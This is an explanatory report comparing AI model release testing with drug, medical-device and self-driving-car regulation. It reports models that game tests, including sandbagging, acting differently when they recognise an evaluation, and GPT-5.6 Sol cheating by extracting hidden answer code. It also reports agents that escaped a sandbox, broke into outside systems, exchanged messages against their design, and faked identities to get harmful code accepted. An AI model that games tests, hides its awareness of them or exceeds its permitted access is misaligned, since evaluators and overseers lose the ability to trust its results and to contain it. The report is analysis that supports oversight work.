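The lack of a significant difference in Hong and colleagues' trial is fairly weak evidence that the models were safe. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed also predicted far more successes than occurred. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such low power hurts the company in a drug trial, because an effective drug may appear useless, but it makes the model look safe in a trial of whether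 AI helps people do something dangerous. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to the largest plausible effect, here a 2.6-fold increase, than to the lack of a significant difference.

The changing product also caused problems in this trial. Participants received two newer models partway through, and developers had released newer ones still by the time the results appeared in February 2026. In a Phase III drug trial, the molecule stays the same throughout, even though the trial can last several years. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since users may become more skilled and developers may build better tools around the models.

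### Elicitation and the meaning of a low score

Toxicologists look for harm by raising the dose until animals fall ill. AI evaluators have no equivalent of a dose, so they rely on elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. If the model still scores badly, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right method, so a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

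An AI evaluation can miss an ability that a model has, somewhat as a drug test can miss harm when the animals absorb little of the drug, as mice did with thalidomide. Toxicologists can check for poor absorption by measuring how much of the drug reaches the blood, but evaluators have no measure of how much of a model's ability they have brought out.

According to the physician's blog post, developers typically ask a team of three to ten experts to try to draw out a dangerous ability. One team's failure doesn't show that another would fail. Suppose one in ten equally skilled teams would find a method that works. The chance that five teams all miss it is:

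0.9⁵ = 59%

The post applies the rule of three to this problem. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups with a budget of $1 million could misuse a model, a developer would need about 3,000 such groups to try to misuse the model and fail, at a cost of roughly $3 billion. No developer is likely to pay for that. Amateurs are cheaper to recruit, and the post cites Gandalf, an online game that had attracted more than a million sessions in which players tried to trick an AI model. But those sessions are weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do.

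A low score can also come from the model's own behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities if it recognises that a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. Researchers call this sandbagging. If it happens, extra work on prompts and tools may not raise the score, and the evaluators may not know anything is wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

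Patients know they are in a trial, which can change how they feel and what they report, so researchers compare the drug with a placebo. The drug itself acts the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, even when it doesn't change the model's behavior.

The closest precedent comes from engineering. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to run their full pollution controls only during those tests. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas AI models seem to acquire evaluation awareness as a by-product of training.

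*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about where a record came from. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

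The experiment also shows that a model's score depends on how it is questioned. A fixed set of questions, which earlier researchers had chosen to suit one model, understated the ability of others by up to 0.08. The scores are also limited because the records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic, and because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted.

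Evaluators often look for unprompted awareness by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* collects these rates from developers' own reports. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. On one set of artificial temptations that resembled its training material, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

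The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of some test runs, as Li and colleagues note. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models mentioned tests more often after training meant to stop them from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests. In 2026, Apollo found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment for this reason.

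Counting how often models mention being tested will miss those that recognise a test without writing it down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the openly available models it tested hardly ever mentioned a test in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaviour. According to the forum post, Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos model and found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audits, and most of these left no trace in the written reasoning. Anthropic had also accidentally let the model's written reasoning affect its rewards in about 8% of training episodes, which may have taught it to leave such thoughts out.

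Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. Bharadwaj, however, describes research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which models seemed safer when they mentioned the test.

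Experiments on a model's internals offer better evidence, because researchers can suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and see what changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Sonnet 4.5, reports that this reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour, though the speaker said questions about causality remained. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic report in which the same kind of change moderately increased misbehaviour, while random changes to the internals had much smaller effects. That comparison makes it less likely that misbehaviour rose simply because the researchers had damaged the model.

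An obvious test may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Xiong and colleagues, whose 2025 work the forum post describes, rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary messages and found that deceptive answers fell by about 25% on average. Because the error may go in either direction, evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness with a single adjustment.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a larger test will still understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of 0.4%, and running more tests will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%. More realistic tests should help. OpenAI has built evaluations from real users' conversations with identifying details removed, and models could barely tell them from actual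 use. But ordinary conversations may include few of the high-stakes situations that evaluators care about most.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

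The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Drug trials raise similar questions, such as how to count patients who stop taking the drug. Statisticians normally choose a rule before they see the results, and METR also had a usual rule, which was to count cheating as failure. But this could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it had not done. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest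 tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. For comparison, METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, so it relied on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it rested partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

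METR found the open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported this and other misbehaviour, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. But METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) support this concern in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reporting that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If frequent and infrequent misbehaviour can both be bad signs, a test that only counts incidents cannot show whether a model is safe. METR says that to judge this, outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release evaluation does not give them.

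### Rare failures among billions of queries

If 10,000 independent test prompts produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three says that the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A drug with that rate of a serious side effect would harm 600 people among two million users. Widely used AI models handle billions of queries a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At one billion, the same rate would mean:

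0.0003 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000 failures a day

The limit applies to dangerous answers, most of which would not lead to an injury. But to lower it to one failure a day, a developer would need 3 billion test prompts without a failure. The rule also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, which is doubtful when some users are trying to get around the safeguards.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that produces a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. They estimate this chance for each prompt, either by repeating it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular dangerous answer. They then take the ten prompts with the highest chances and project how high the chance would go in a larger set. If p is the highest chance expected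 among n prompts, their method assumes that for large n:

−ln p = c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants estimated from the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a dangerous answer |
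|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures, but a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts were fairly accurate. When they used 900 prompts to predict the results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider set of tests, their method underestimated the risk of the riskiest prompt about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

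The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same mix as those in the test, and that the pattern among the riskiest prompts continues beyond the data. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks the first assumption. The forecast also relies on only ten prompts, so it is sensitive to which ones are in the test. The researchers checked forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 10,000 prompts to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase. Developers can therefore use the method as a warning that a clean result is misleading, but not yet to show that a model is safe at the scale of a day's use.

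### Harm during the test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off many of their safeguards to see what they could do. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* describes how the models used a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software to escape their sandbox and reach the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Megha Prasad writes in *AI Is Advancing Fast, But Can Humans Still Control It?* that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that act on their own using software tools) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Hundreds of them took part in the attack.

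Other evaluators had similar trouble. Tondapu's *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* reports that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, agents in an AISI evaluation did things online that they had no permission to do in 10 out of 122 runs. One of them made up identities to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer turned it down. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It stopped the runs and found no resulting harm.

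These conditions make the incidents a poor guide to how often models would do such things in ordinary use. Business Standard accepts that AI experts could rightly call the OpenAI test unrepresentative. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, takes the breach more seriously. He argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, though the agents did not try to take over completely or treat humans as obstacles. His comparison is speculative, but the containment failure still matters even though the safeguards were off, because OpenAI meant the sandbox to hold without them. The breach is also direct evidence of what the models can do to real systems, which most evaluations can only estimate.

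Drug trials have injured people too, including volunteers in Rennes and at Northwick Park, but they had agreed to take part and Hugging Face had not. The FDA's oversight of drugs also starts before the first human test. An AI rule that applied only at release would not cover harm during testing or theft before release. A failed drug can be stored safely, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal and use a model its developer never released. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for some development work, such as training a very large model.

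### What AI evaluators can do that drug testers cannot

Some of these problems are easier to study in AI than in medicine. Evaluators can restart a model from the same state and run a prompt thousands of times, changing one word or one tool each time, while drug researchers can't repeat a patient's first exposure to a drug. Automated tests also cost much less than a pivotal drug trial, so a developer can rerun them whenever it changes the model. But trials like Hong's, which measure how much a model helps people, are still slow and expensive.

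Evaluators can also test a model with its safeguards removed, which lets them measure what the model can do separately from how well the safeguards contain it. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. Toxicologists can look for a drug's toxic doses in animals, but they cannot deliberately give those doses to human volunteers.

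Researchers can also look inside a model, as Anthropic did when it found evaluation awareness that did not appear in Mythos's written output. But a detector trained to find signs of evaluation awareness may pick up something else that often occurs with it, and an AI system's description of another model's internals may include made-up details. Changing the internal signal and observing how the model's behavior changes is a stronger test, but outside evaluators usually cannot do this because developers keep the internals of their best models private.

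Repeating a test can also make it less informative. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR found in its review of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model pretended to share its developer's aims on reworded versions of some published test prompts but not on the originals, so a developer who reran only the originals would have missed this behavior. METR took the difference as a sign that training had fitted the model to the original prompts.

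## How regulators judge AI in medical devices and cars

Safety regulators already oversee some AI systems because the law covered those kinds of product before they used AI. Software that checks brain scans for strokes is a medical device, and a driverless taxi is a motor vehicle. These products are easier to test than a general-purpose model because each has one job, and testers can compare it with a doctor, a driver or an older device doing the same job. But the rules for devices and cars often require less evidence than drug law does.

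### Clearance by equivalence

Most medical devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company must show the FDA that its device has the same intended use as one already legally on sale and is as safe and effective despite any technical differences. If the company does so, the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" and clears it. The FDA may require performance tests, but it usually doesn't require trials on patients. A device with no equivalent on the market must take a stricter route, either De Novo classification or premarket approval.

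A company that shows its device is equivalent to an earlier one doesn't have to prove again what the earlier company proved, but the earlier company may have relied on equivalence too. Small losses in performance could also add up. Suppose the first device detects 90% of strokes and the FDA accepts each successor if it is at most two percentage points worse than the last. The fifth successor could detect only 80%.

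Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. The FDA had cleared 97.1% of them through 510(k). Companies reported a clinical study for 505 devices (55.9%), said there was none for 218 (24.1%), and did not say either way for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised. At least 193 were retrospective, meaning researchers ran the software on existing records, and about half of the summaries didn't give the design.

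Most clinical studies of these devices measure accuracy, which is a stand-in for better health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied partly on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries. The paper overstates the contrast with other products by claiming that drugs and implantable devices need proof of clinical impact. The FDA approves many drugs on surrogate endpoints, and Windecker and colleagues found that it had cleared even the implanted AI devices through 510(k).

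Some devices don't need an outcome trial. For software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, comparing its measurements with those of experts may be enough. An outcome trial matters more for a tool that tells doctors whom to treat, because an accurate warning helps a patient only if it arrives in time and someone acts on it.

### Missing validation and early recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after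 adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

That analysis did not adjust for whether a device was pure software or included hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did so for Windecker's 903 devices. Before adjustment, their data show an even larger gap. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but they had also recalled 12.1% of the devices that included hardware and 2.1% of those that were only software. After adjustment for this and other differences, a typical device with no earlier safety reports had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it lacked a clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The ranges around both estimates are wide and overlap almost completely.

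The link between missing validation and recalls is plausible, but the best-adjusted estimate is weak. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm, because someone has to notice the fault first. Users will soon complain about crashes, but may not notice for years that the software misses one tumour in ten.

### Approving changes in advance

A device company may want to retrain its software every few months, and submitting a new application each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and how they could affect safety. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

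For example, the maker of a stroke detector might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The company could commit to releasing a new version only if that version detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of scans that are never used for training. As with trial registration, the test and the pass mark are fixed before anyone knows the result. But the company still runs the test, and if it tries many versions on the same scans, one may pass by luck.

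### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, though the FDA had not cleared it. Epic reported that it distinguished patients who develop sepsis from those who don't with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

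Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The model issued alerts in 18% of them but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Out of 1,000 stays, that means:

70 with sepsis, of which the model flagged about 23 and missed 47

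180 with an alert, of which about 157 were false alarms

Karandeep Singh, who led the University of Michigan research, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns partly to predict what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, when a warning would be useless. A later study of 77,000 patients found the same problem with timing (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)).

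Performance also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the first version gave AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital therefore could not predict the model's performance from a validation done elsewhere.

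These results are for the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was in line with or better than Epic's own figures. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, largely because few patients had the condition. At one site, the model correctly did not flag 96% of patients without sepsis, but four out of five alerts were still false.

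Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total (60% of the remaining 70%). The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

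The FDA has also changed its position on which software counts as a medical device. Congress had exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions, but in 2022 the agency said that a tool giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device, according to MedTech Dive. The agency loosened that guidance in January 2026. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026) notes that use in time-critical decisions no longer automatically makes software a device. The new guidance still lists time-critical sepsis alarms as devices (CITI Program), and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the change is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

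The FDA has reviewed sepsis tools from some of Epic's competitors. It authorised one from Prenosis in 2024, and in April 2026 it found one from Bayesian Health substantially equivalent to an existing device, without approving any future changes in advance (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026)). Bayesian Health's tool has better evidence than most. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a study of 764,000 patient visits in which patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the tool's alerts. But the study didn't assign alerts at random, and clinicians may respond faster to patients who are easier to diagnose and treat.

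### Permission to drive

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards and can order recalls, but as of early 2026 none of its standards tested how well a computer drives. A car that has the usual controls and meets the existing standards can carry any driving software. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

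US states decide whether a car may drive on their roads without a human driver. One California agency issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, and another licenses paid rides. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles but relies largely on companies' own statements that they meet the conditions.

Before companies remove the driver from a self-driving car, they usually gather three kinds of evidence. In simulation they can run millions of situations, including crashes too dangerous to stage, but only those that engineers have thought to model. On a test track they can check the real brakes and sensors in a few of these situations. On public roads they can test the car in real traffic with a safety driver, but the driver takes over in time to prevent most crashes, so the company has to estimate what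 would have happened otherwise.

A state permit also depends on the company being honest. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to expand its paid driverless taxi service. That October, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with no driver. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

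In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Rules from 2022 extend this to fully automated vehicles, with a limit of 1,500 of each type a year. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to relax that limit. The maker must define where and in what conditions the vehicle can drive, analyse the hazards, and show that its simulations match reality. The authority audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. National traffic law still determines where the vehicle may operate.

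Britain also requires type approval, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving. Under the Act, self-driving vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and tired drivers. Withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. Ministers planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

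### How many miles without a death

Americans suffered 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. By the rule of three, a company that wants 95% confidence that its cars do no worse would need to drive this far without a single death:

3 / (1.26 / 100,000,000) ≈ 238 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 11 years to cover the 240 million or so miles without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) put the distance at 275 million miles because the death rate for human drivers was lower then.

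The test is also very hard to pass. The table shows the chance that a fleet would complete 238 million miles with no deaths.

| Fleet's true death rate | Expected deaths | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One-tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

Cars twice as safe as human drivers would therefore fail about four times out of five. After one death, the company would need about 376 million miles in total to reach the same confidence. The EU rules suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. At 25 mph, this is about a third of the American death rate. A company would need to drive 750 million miles without a death to show that its cars meet this target.

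No regulator requires driverless cars to cover enough miles before release to compare their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. A company could hardly comply, because each software update would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still applied. Less severe crashes are common enough to measure sooner. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is strong evidence, although it comes from the company and human drivers' crashes are less completely reported. The cars were already driving without anyone at the wheel, so the results could justify expanding the service but not starting it.

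### When the product has no single job

Device and car regulators can test a product against a defined job, which evaluators of frontier models usually cannot do. Michigan's researchers could show that Epic's model fell short because everyone agreed that it should predict sepsis, even though they disagreed about when sepsis begins. A general-purpose model has no single task to be judged on and no obvious human to compare it with. Regulators can also limit a device to certain patients or a driverless taxi to certain streets, and order a recall if it performs badly within those limits.

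In other respects the weaknesses are the same. Companies run most of the tests, the tests often measure a stand-in for harm, and the product can change afterwards. The FDA now faces the harder version of the problem, as companies build medical devices on general-purpose models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In the paper, which is not official guidance, the FDA suggests assessing a device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour and then with evidence from realistic clinical work, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Devices that act on their own or whose errors could do serious harm would get more scrutiny.

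Examining an AI device the way doctors are examined makes sense when nobody can test every question a patient might ask. But examiners can assume that a doctor has ordinary human experience, while a model may answer a hard question correctly and then fail on an easy one.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)). This approach depends on someone checking how the devices perform once they are in use. Epic's first model was in use for about three years before the Michigan team published its validation, although the hospitals that relied on the model had the records to test it throughout that time.

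## How AI developers decide on release from their own tests

In the United States, the company that builds a frontier model also decides whether its test results are good enough for release. The largest developers have published frameworks that explain how they will decide. Each sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards. These safeguards reduce the harm a capable model can do, and include training it to refuse dangerous requests, blocking dangerous answers with automatic classifiers, monitoring users and restricting access.

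### From evaluation to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

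OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies. The scores don't settle the decision, because the group also considers how good the tests were.

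If the model has reached a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could happen and choose safeguards against each. They decide how to test each safeguard and what result is good enough. For example, red teamers may try to get past the model's refusals, and staff may measure how quickly monitors catch a dangerous user. A second report describes these results and the risk that remains. The advisory group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

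OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. A numerical threshold would be hard to justify for disasters that have never happened, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the company held two models to the same standard.

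OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group that advises on the decision and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results, but they can't block a release. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only when it thinks a release warrants them. FDA managers can also overrule their reviewers, as they did with Elevidys, but unlike OpenAI, the FDA doesn't sell the products it approves.

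Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow much the same sequence. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be close to a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches one, internal councils review and approve the company's response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

| | Who decides | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI may weaken its safeguards, under conditions |
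| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some directors | Since February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils on safety, responsibility and compliance | Its February 2025 framework warned that it might not follow the framework if others did not adopt similar rules |

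### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use the other model. It works reasonably well for misuse, but less well for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because a second poorly controlled model adds to the danger of the first. Under the clause, safeguards could also gradually weaken at every developer if each stays slightly more protective than the least careful one, much as small losses can add up when the FDA clears each medical device by comparison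 with the last. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Such promises were once common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that developers' policies shared. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge for cases in which it has no significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors kept going.

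Anthropic justified this change by citing competition, and no test result caused it. The argument has some force, because a careful developer that stops loses its influence over what the others do. But an exception for close races could cover most of the cases in which the pledge would have mattered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

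In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports on whether the company has met these goals, and staff, the board and the trust see an unredacted version. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releases, because it promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Outsiders can criticise the published argument but cannot stop a release.

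### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

A developer often cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold at which it plans to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards.

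The earlier rule for following up a warning also applies to safeguards: they are worthwhile if the harm they are expected to prevent is greater than their cost. If there is a 5% chance that a model could contribute to $10 billion of harm, and safeguards would prevent half of it, they are worth up to $250 million. A developer who waited for proof that the model could contribute to such harm would ignore most of that value.

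Treating a threshold as reached also shifts the burden of proof, as the 1938 Act did for drugs. Evaluators must now show that the model lacks the ability, rather than that it has it. This becomes harder as models improve, because a low score is only a lower bound on ability. Eventually no capable model will pass, and the release decision will depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards work.

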